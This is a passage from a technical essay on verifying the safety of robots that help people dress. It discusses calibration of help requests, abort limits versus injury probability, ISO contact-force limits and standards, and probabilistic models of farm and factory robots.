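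A lower threshold leads to fewer misses but more questions. The researchers choose it using calibration scenarios in which they know the person's intention. For each candidate setting, they test the hypothesis that the right action is missing from the robot's set more often than a chosen limit allows, and they keep only the settings for which they can reject this hypothesis. Lidard and colleagues used 400 scenarios, with limits of 15% for navigation tasks and 25% for sorting objects. At the 15% limit, a setting passes only if the right action is missing in at most about 40 of the 400 scenarios. This procedure guarantees, with 99% probability over the choice of calibration scenarios, that the miss rate in new scenarios will be within the limit.

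In one simulated task, a robot car and a car with a simulated human driver had to cross a room through five narrow hallways without choosing the same one. The robot succeeded in 86% of runs and asked for help in 27%. With an earlier method under the same limit, it succeeded in 87% but asked for help in 58%. Without help, it succeeded in 59%.

The guarantee holds however bad the predictor is, because a bad one leads to more questions. The method also handles repeated errors better than a confusion matrix does. For tasks with several steps, Lidard and colleagues calibrate on whole interactions and count an interaction as a miss if the right action is missing at any step, so the count already includes errors that tend to occur together. This requires each calibration case to be a complete interaction. Collecting the data took about eight hours for physical robots sorting household objects, and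 would take much longer with people putting on coats.

A limit of 15% is far too high for a robot that might pull on a shoulder. Lowering it to 1% at the same 99% confidence takes at least 459 scenarios without a miss. The limit also applies only to the average over all scenarios. A 15% limit would still hold if the robot misread one user in ten every time, as long as it misread the others in no more than 5.5% of cases.

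The new scenarios must come from the same distribution as the calibration scenarios, so a new group of users or a new building requires new data. A wrong action can also break this assumption during a task, because it puts the robot in a situation that the calibration did not cover. Lidard and colleagues allow for this by adding the limit on misses to any other limit. If calibration limits requests for help to 30% and misses to 15%, the overall guaranteed limit on requests is 45%.

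The method also assumes that people answer the robot's questions correctly. This is reasonable when the robot asks which bin a toy carrot belongs in, but a person being dressed by a robot may say "I'm fine" when they are not, because they do not want to be a nuisance.

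## From a bounded failure probability to physical safety

Good data make a computed probability more trustworthy, but the probability describes only the event in the model. For example, one requirement in the garment-snag study is that the robot aborts with probability at most 0.1. To conclude from this that the person is unlikely to be hurt, a safety case has to establish five further claims.

| Claim | What has to be true | Evidence that can support it |
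|---|---|---|
| Complete hazards | The failure states cover every way the robot could hurt someone | Expert hazard analysis, accident reports |
| Faithful abstraction | The model's states and probabilities match the robot and its users | Physical trials, simulation, statistical estimation |
| Correct software | The robot runs the policy that was checked | Code verification, testing against the model |
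| Tolerable contact | The forces the robot may apply do not injure this person | Force measurements, medical data on pain and injury |
| Acceptable harm | The remaining injuries are rare and mild enough | Injury records, decisions by regulators, carers and users |

If B is again the set of failure states, the probability of injury in one dressing is

P(injury) = P(B) × P(injury | B) + P(not B) × P(injury | not B)

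Model checking can bound P(B), but it does not give the probability of injury when the robot enters B or when it does not. A person can be injured during a dressing that the model counts as successful, for example by a permitted force that causes a bruise or by an accident that nobody listed. If one successful dressing in 10,000 hurts someone, a robot that never enters B still injures people at that rate.

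### How an abort limit can cause injuries

An abort may be the safest thing the robot can do. Suppose a sleeve catches badly in 12% of dressings. Stopping then hurts the person 0.5% of the time, perhaps because they stumble with one arm in the coat, while pulling through hurts them 5% of the time. These invented numbers give:

| Robot's response to a bad snag | Probability of an abort | Injuries per 10,000 dressings |
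|---|---|---|
| Always stops | 0.12 | 6 |
| Stops in five cases out of six, otherwise pulls through | 0.10 | 15 |

Only the second robot meets the limit of 0.1, but it hurts two and a half times as many people as the first. A limit on aborts is still a reasonable requirement for usefulness, because an abort can leave the person half dressed. A safety requirement would limit the probability that the robot pulls while the sleeve is caught, and the model needs a state for that event.

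### What a state called "snagged" leaves out

A Markov chain represents a snag as a single step, but in reality the tension in the sleeve rises for as long as the gripper keeps moving. Suppose the cloth adds 5 newtons of tension per centimetre. If the gripper keeps moving at 20 centimetres per second for 0.3 seconds after the robot detects the snag, it adds 30 newtons. At 5 centimetres per second, it adds 7.5 newtons. The chain represents both cases with the same transition from "snagged" to "stopped", and in both the sleeve stays taut until the gripper eases back.

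The person moves too. Delgado Bellamy and colleagues' system requirements include tracking a limb through movements of up to 200 millimetres. If the person pulled an arm back that far while the gripper held the same taut sleeve still, the tension would rise by 100 newtons.

The effect on the body depends on where the force acts, its direction and the area it is spread over. A pull of 60 newtons at the hand, at right angles to a straight arm 60 centimetres long, puts a torque of 36 newton metres on the shoulder. The same pull along the arm produces almost no torque. A force of 60 newtons spread over 10 square centimetres of cloth produces a pressure of 6 N/cm², but the same force concentrated on the end of a zip could produce 200 N/cm².

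A modeller could split "snagged" into bands of force, but would then need to measure how often the tension moves from one band to the next. Published forces are only a partial guide. Sun and colleagues capped the force at the robot's tool at 120 newtons in their dressing trials, but this does not show what participants felt. One force study that Delgado Bellamy and colleagues review used a modelled arm in a simulated dressing.

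### Contact limits for healthy workers

The best-known contact limits come from ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 technical specification for industrial robots that share a workspace with people. For sustained contact, in which the robot presses on or traps part of the body, its limits include:

| Body region | Force (N) | Pressure (N/cm²) |
|---|---|---|
| Face | 65 | 110 |
| Abdomen | 110 | 140 |
| Chest | 140 | 120–170 |
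| Upper arm and elbow | 150 | 190–220 |
| Forearm and wrist | 160 | 180–190 |
| Back and shoulders | 210 | 160–210 |

The limits for brief impacts are twice as high, except on the skull and face, where the specification does not allow them. A force of 120 newtons would be within the limit for the upper arm but nearly twice the limit for the face.

The pressure limits are based on a study of the pressure at which 100 healthy adults began to feel pain. This is a sensible basis for factory workers, because pain usually starts well before injury and a worker can pull away. But someone with very thin skin or brittle bones may be injured before feeling pain, and someone with nerve damage may feel nothing. A person with a weak arm may be unable to pull away from a robot that is holding their sleeve.

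The limits also do not cover pressure that lasts for minutes. A blood-pressure cuff at 150 mmHg, or about 2 N/cm², stops blood flow in most people's arms. A tight sleeve could therefore do harm at about a hundredth of the upper-arm pressure limit if a stalled robot left it in place.

Delgado Bellamy and colleagues argue that general standards cannot cover the variety of people who need physical help, some of whom are unusually sensitive to touch, and that robots should adapt to the individual. A physiotherapist might lower the force limit and set a permitted range of movement for each user. The safety case would then need evidence that the robot applies the right person's settings.

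### Standards and law in December 2026

A revised edition of ISO 10218, the safety standard for industrial robots, appeared in 2025 after nearly eight years of work. According to The Robot Report, it incorporates the requirements for collaborative robots that used to be in ISO/TS 15066. Anyone relying on the 2016 limits should check them against the new edition.

*Safety Controller Synthesis for Collaborative Robots* (Gleirscher and Calinescu, 2020) summarises the four safety modes in the older specification. The robot can stop when a person enters its workspace, move only when a person guides it by hand, adjust its speed to the person's distance, or limit its power and force. A dressing robot works very close to its user, so the first and third modes would stop it from doing its job. Unless a carer guides the arm by hand, only power and force limiting remains, and it is safe only if the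 limits are right.

ISO 10218 is for industrial workplaces. The standard for personal care robots is ISO 13482, whose first edition (ISO, 2014) covers mobile servants, physical assistants and machines that carry people. It sets requirements for inherently safe design, protective measures and the information that comes with the robot. The second edition, more broadly titled *Safety requirements for service robots*, also includes commercial uses. According to ISO, it takes account of the conditions for physical contact and adds information on functional safety, which is the reliability of protective functions.

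In June 2026, ISO still listed the new edition of ISO 13482 as a final draft awaiting formal approval, with the 2014 edition in force. The testing company Intertek refers to "EN ISO 13482:2026" in a webinar announcement, *Service Robots, EN ISO 13482 & UL 3300*, so the new edition has probably been published or soon will be. A manufacturer would need to confirm its publication before claiming to comply with it.

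A new edition may not set force limits for frail users. IEEE Spectrum's *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (2026) reports an objection from Jae-Seong Lee, a technology policy researcher at a Korean institute, that the proposed update covers hazard identification and risk assessment but sets no limits and proposes no test methods. If Lee is right, a manufacturer could follow the update and still have to decide how hard a robot may pull on a frail user's shoulder.

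The new edition also excludes medical applications. A dressing robot sold to compensate for a disability might count as a medical device, and other rules would then apply. A further standard is at an early stage. In April 2026 ISO had a working draft of safety requirements common to industrial and service robots, which notes that people of any age or ability may use service robots.

The European Union's Machinery Regulation is due to apply from 20 January 2027, so in December 2026 the older Machinery Directive still governs these products. Genorma's catalogue entry *prEN ISO 13482* links the draft standard to both laws. The regulation requires an outside body to assess machine-learning safety components whose behaviour can change over time. This requirement could affect a learned monitor that decides when a dressing robot must stop, if the monitor keeps learning in use.

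### One in ten dressings and one in a million hours

Safety standards often rate a protective function by its dangerous failures per hour. In IEC 61508, the lowest safety integrity level, SIL 1, allows between one dangerous failure per million hours and one per 100,000 hours. SIL 2 is ten times stricter. The 2011 edition of ISO 10218 set a default of less than one dangerous failure per million hours for industrial robots' safety functions.

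The dressing study's limit of one abort in ten tasks is not directly comparable with a limit on dangerous failures, because the two apply to different events. A dangerous failure disables a safeguard, as when a force sensor is stuck at zero. An abort is a task failure and often happens because a safeguard has worked, so a robot with a perfect force limiter could still abort every dressing. Over a five-minute dressing, a dangerous failure rate of one in a million per hour gives a probability of about 0.00000008. This is more than a million times smaller than the study's 0.1, but the difference does not show that the study's limit is too lax.

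The abort rate does help to show how often the robot needs its safeguards. If the robot dresses someone twice a day and aborts one dressing in ten, always because the force limiter triggers, the limiter has to act 73 times a year. The percentage bands that Zhao and colleagues cite are for functions needed no more than about once a year, so designers should use the hourly failure rate for this limiter instead. A limiter that failed 10% of the time, the most that the lowest band allows, would let the robot pull too hard about seven times a year.

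### Farm robots with injury states

Some models from other fields do include injury. *Probabilistic model-checking of collaborative robots* (Guevara, Khalid and colleagues, 2024) uses PRISM to study a wheeled farm robot that carries fruit trays, picks fruit or treats strawberry plants with ultraviolet light. The MDP distinguishes collisions after which the robot stops from those after which it keeps moving, and it counts an injury if the ultraviolet light is on while a person is within 7 metres.

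The researchers chose the failure probabilities themselves and varied one kind of failure at a time. The table shows some of the results for carrying trays, with the rest of the safety system in its best assumed condition and a 10% chance of an unplanned encounter. Each result is the maximum probability of at least one such collision during a complete job.

| What fails | Type of collision | Fails 10% of the time | Always fails |
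|---|---|---|---|
| Contact sensor | Robot keeps moving | 1.7% | 15.7% |
| Recognition of a worker's gesture | Robot stops | 14.4% | 78.9% |
| Visitor's understanding of the alerts | Robot stops | 14.2% | 36.2% |
| Tracking of a visitor's position | Robot stops | 14.2% | 16.1% |

The contact sensor hardly affects how often the robot hits someone, which happens in about 16% of jobs either way. It determines whether the robot stops after a collision. Misread gestures matter far more, because the robot may mistake a stop signal for another command and move towards the worker. The dressing models do not represent this kind of harmful misprediction. A care robot could make the same mistake if it read a raised hand as permission to continue.

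The percentages would not apply to care robots. Even in the best case, the model assumes a 20% chance that the robot fails to detect a person at 7 metres in time. Guevara and colleagues also say that the results do not measure severity, so a light bump counts the same as a broken leg. Their conclusion gives an injury probability of about 41% for untrained people near the ultraviolet lamp when detection is good, but this is for the case in which the rest of the safety system performs worst. When the rest of the system performs best, the probability is 17.8%.

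A dressing model could use the farm model's distinction between a robot that reacts and one that does not, but it could not treat all contact as injury, as the farm model does, because a dressing robot touches its user every time. Useful states might be "pull above the user's limit, robot eases off" and "pull above the user's limit, robot continues". The farm model is encouragingly small, with at most about 173,000 states, and PRISM checked each property in under nine seconds.

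In *Probabilistic modelling and safety assurance of an agriculture robot providing light-treatment*, Adam, Ye and colleagues (2025) modelled a similar robot as a DTMC. They drew diagrams of how the robot, its detector and a person behave, and used software to translate them into PRISM code. Their model counts an injury when a person is within 3 metres of the robot while it moves between rows. Someone standing 5 metres from the lamp could therefore count as injured in the other model but not in this one. Neither model includes how long the exposure lasts, although burns depend on it.

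The study compares detectors before purchase. With no working detector, the probability of injury was above 0.1. An average detector, which recognises a person 40% of the time at long range and 70% at medium range, reduced it about tenfold. A detector that was right 99% of the time at both ranges reduced it about a hundredfold. Adam and colleagues equate these reductions with SIL 1 and SIL 2.

That claim goes further than the model can support. A safety integrity level also requires evidence about hardware faults and how engineers developed the software, and the researchers assumed the 99% rather than measuring it. Their query also calculates the probability that the person is in danger at a particular step, not the probability that they have been in danger at any point up to then. If the probability were 0.01 at each of 50 steps, the probability of at least one dangerous moment could be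 anywhere from 0.01 to 0.5. A care home could use the same kind of comparison to choose between two monitors, as long as it calculated the probability of danger over the whole session.

### Verified safety controllers in a factory

Guevara and colleagues analyse an existing safety system, while Gleirscher and Calinescu generate a new one, using the example of a robot arm that shares a workbench and a spot welder with an operator. For each hazard, the engineer specifies how the system detects it, how the controller may respond, when work can resume and what accident could follow. Their software turns this specification into an MDP, from which PRISM selects a policy.

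In the largest model, which has seven hazards and accidents, a policy optimized for effective use of the safety measures avoided an accident with probability 1 from all 36 unsafe states examined. A policy optimized for productivity avoided one with an average probability of 0.72, and an accident was certain from at least one unsafe state. The choice of objective can therefore undo the benefit of a verified design, just as limiting aborts can reward a robot for pulling harder.

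The probability of 1 applies once the controller has sensed a hazard. In the model, the range finder misses an approaching operator 5% of the time, and an operator who stays close to the active welder has an accident 20% of the time if the controller doesn't respond. So about 1% of approaches would end in an accident that the controller had no chance to prevent. Gleirscher and Calinescu had to guess these probabilities because they could not collect data from the factory. They also note that someone must translate the controller into executable code and verify the translation to support the "correct software" claim in a safety case.

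The model's most useful feature for a care robot is that it represents the operator's actual position separately from the range finder's reading. A model of robot-assisted dressing could separate the person's actual condition from the monitor's output in the same way. The recovery steps would be harder to transfer, because the factory controller stops the machines and resumes work after the operator has left, and a person with one arm in a sleeve cannot leave.

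Stefanakos, Calinescu and colleagues (2022), in *Safety Controller Synthesis for a Mobile Manufacturing Cobot*, show how much depends on treating a stop as safe. Their mobile robot can respond to a hazard in three ways, each with assumed scores for risk and delay. For one movement, the scores are:

| Response | Risk | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | 0 | 20 |
| Detour | 1 | 15 |
| Slow down | 2 | 13 |

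The software searches for controllers with the best combinations of low risk and short delay. A risk of zero for stopping is plausible for a robot that drives around a factory. If the robot were holding a taut sleeve and stopping had a risk of 3, stopping would be riskier and slower than the detour, and none of the best controllers would use it. Someone adapting the method for care robots would have to replace these scores with evidence about what happens to people when the robot stops.

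### Bounding motion and force directly

Other methods work with positions, speeds and forces instead of a short list of states. *Provably Safe and Efficient Motion Planning with Uncertain Human Dynamics* (Li, Figueroa and colleagues, 2021) defines safety as either avoiding a collision or keeping its impact within a safe limit. Its planner guarantees this with high probability, given a model of the person's movement and its uncertainty. In tests with a robot that dressed a person, allowing gentle contact let the robot find efficient movements where avoiding all contact would have been nearly impossible.

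This is much closer to a claim about injury than a limit on aborts is, but it still depends on the model of human movement and on an impact limit that suits the user. A sleeve can also strain a shoulder without the robot hitting anyone, so garment tension needs a limit too.

A stochastic barrier function can bound the probability that a continuous quantity, such as tension, ever becomes dangerous. It assigns a number B(x) to each physical condition x. The number is never negative, is at least 1 wherever x is unsafe, and rises by at most c per step on average. The probability of reaching an unsafe condition within N steps is then at most

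B(x₀) + cN

where x₀ is the starting condition.

For example, let x be the difference between the actual and intended tension in newtons, and suppose anything beyond 40 is unsafe. In each step, the controller removes 20% of the difference, and a random disturbance with a standard deviation of 2 newtons adds to it. With B(x) = x²/40², c is 4/1,600, or 0.0025. Starting from the intended tension, the bound is 0.05 after 20 steps. A two-minute dressing with ten steps a second has 1,200 steps, and the bound is then 3, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1.

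If the disturbances follow a normal distribution, a better function, B(x) = x⁴/40⁴, lowers c to about 0.000058 and the bound for 1,200 steps to 0.07. The true probability is far smaller, because the difference is typically only about 3 newtons. *Safety verification of discrete-time stochastic systems* (Mathiesen, 2026) develops ways to find such functions automatically, including one family whose bounds approach the best that the method can achieve.

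The other main approach that Mathiesen develops divides the continuous space into cells and calculates a range for the probability of moving between them. This produces an MDP with interval probabilities, which a model checker can solve. Unlike a hand-drawn dressing model, this MDP is linked mathematically to the equations of motion. But a robot arm with seven joints needs 14 numbers for the joints' positions and speeds, and dividing the range of each into ten intervals gives 100 trillion cells before the model includes the person or the coat. Mathiesen's test systems include quadcopter models with up to eight dimensions. A more compact representation reduces the memory required, but for now a separate model of sleeve tension is a more realistic target than a model of the whole dressing task.

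These methods also need equations that describe the system. Mathiesen offers a data-driven method for when the equations are partly unknown, as they would be for cloth on a moving arm. The engineer must still specify which tensions are unsafe, so the problem of setting limits for frail users remains.

### What task-level checking adds to a force limit

Defenders of task-level checking can reply that it was never meant to replace force limits. Gleirscher and Calinescu list eight kinds of safety measure, from fences to emergency stops. They place verified safety controllers among the measures that prevent hazards, and power and force limits among those that make an accident less severe. Rafiq and colleagues likewise put their Markov model in a control layer above the one that reacts to force.

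Checking a task-level model is useful even when the robot has a force limiter, because a force limit cannot detect every problem. Suppose the limit is 50 newtons and the robot pulls on a caught sleeve ten times at 45 newtons. The limiter never acts, but the person's shoulder may be sore. A task-level model can count attempts, so a model checker can verify that the robot asks for help after the second one. It can also calculate the probability that the robot will leave someone with one arm in a coat, which no force measurement would reveal.

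A calculation can also combine the layers. If the task model predicts that the force limiter will have to act 73 times a year per user, and it fails once in 1,000 demands in tests, a care home with 40 users can expect about three unprotected pulls a year. The managers can then ask how many of those pulls would injure someone and whether that number is acceptable.

If the same force sensor both detected snags and triggered the limiter, one fault could disable both safeguards, and multiplying their failure probabilities would understate the risk. The safety case would then need either a second sensor or a model with a state for the shared fault.
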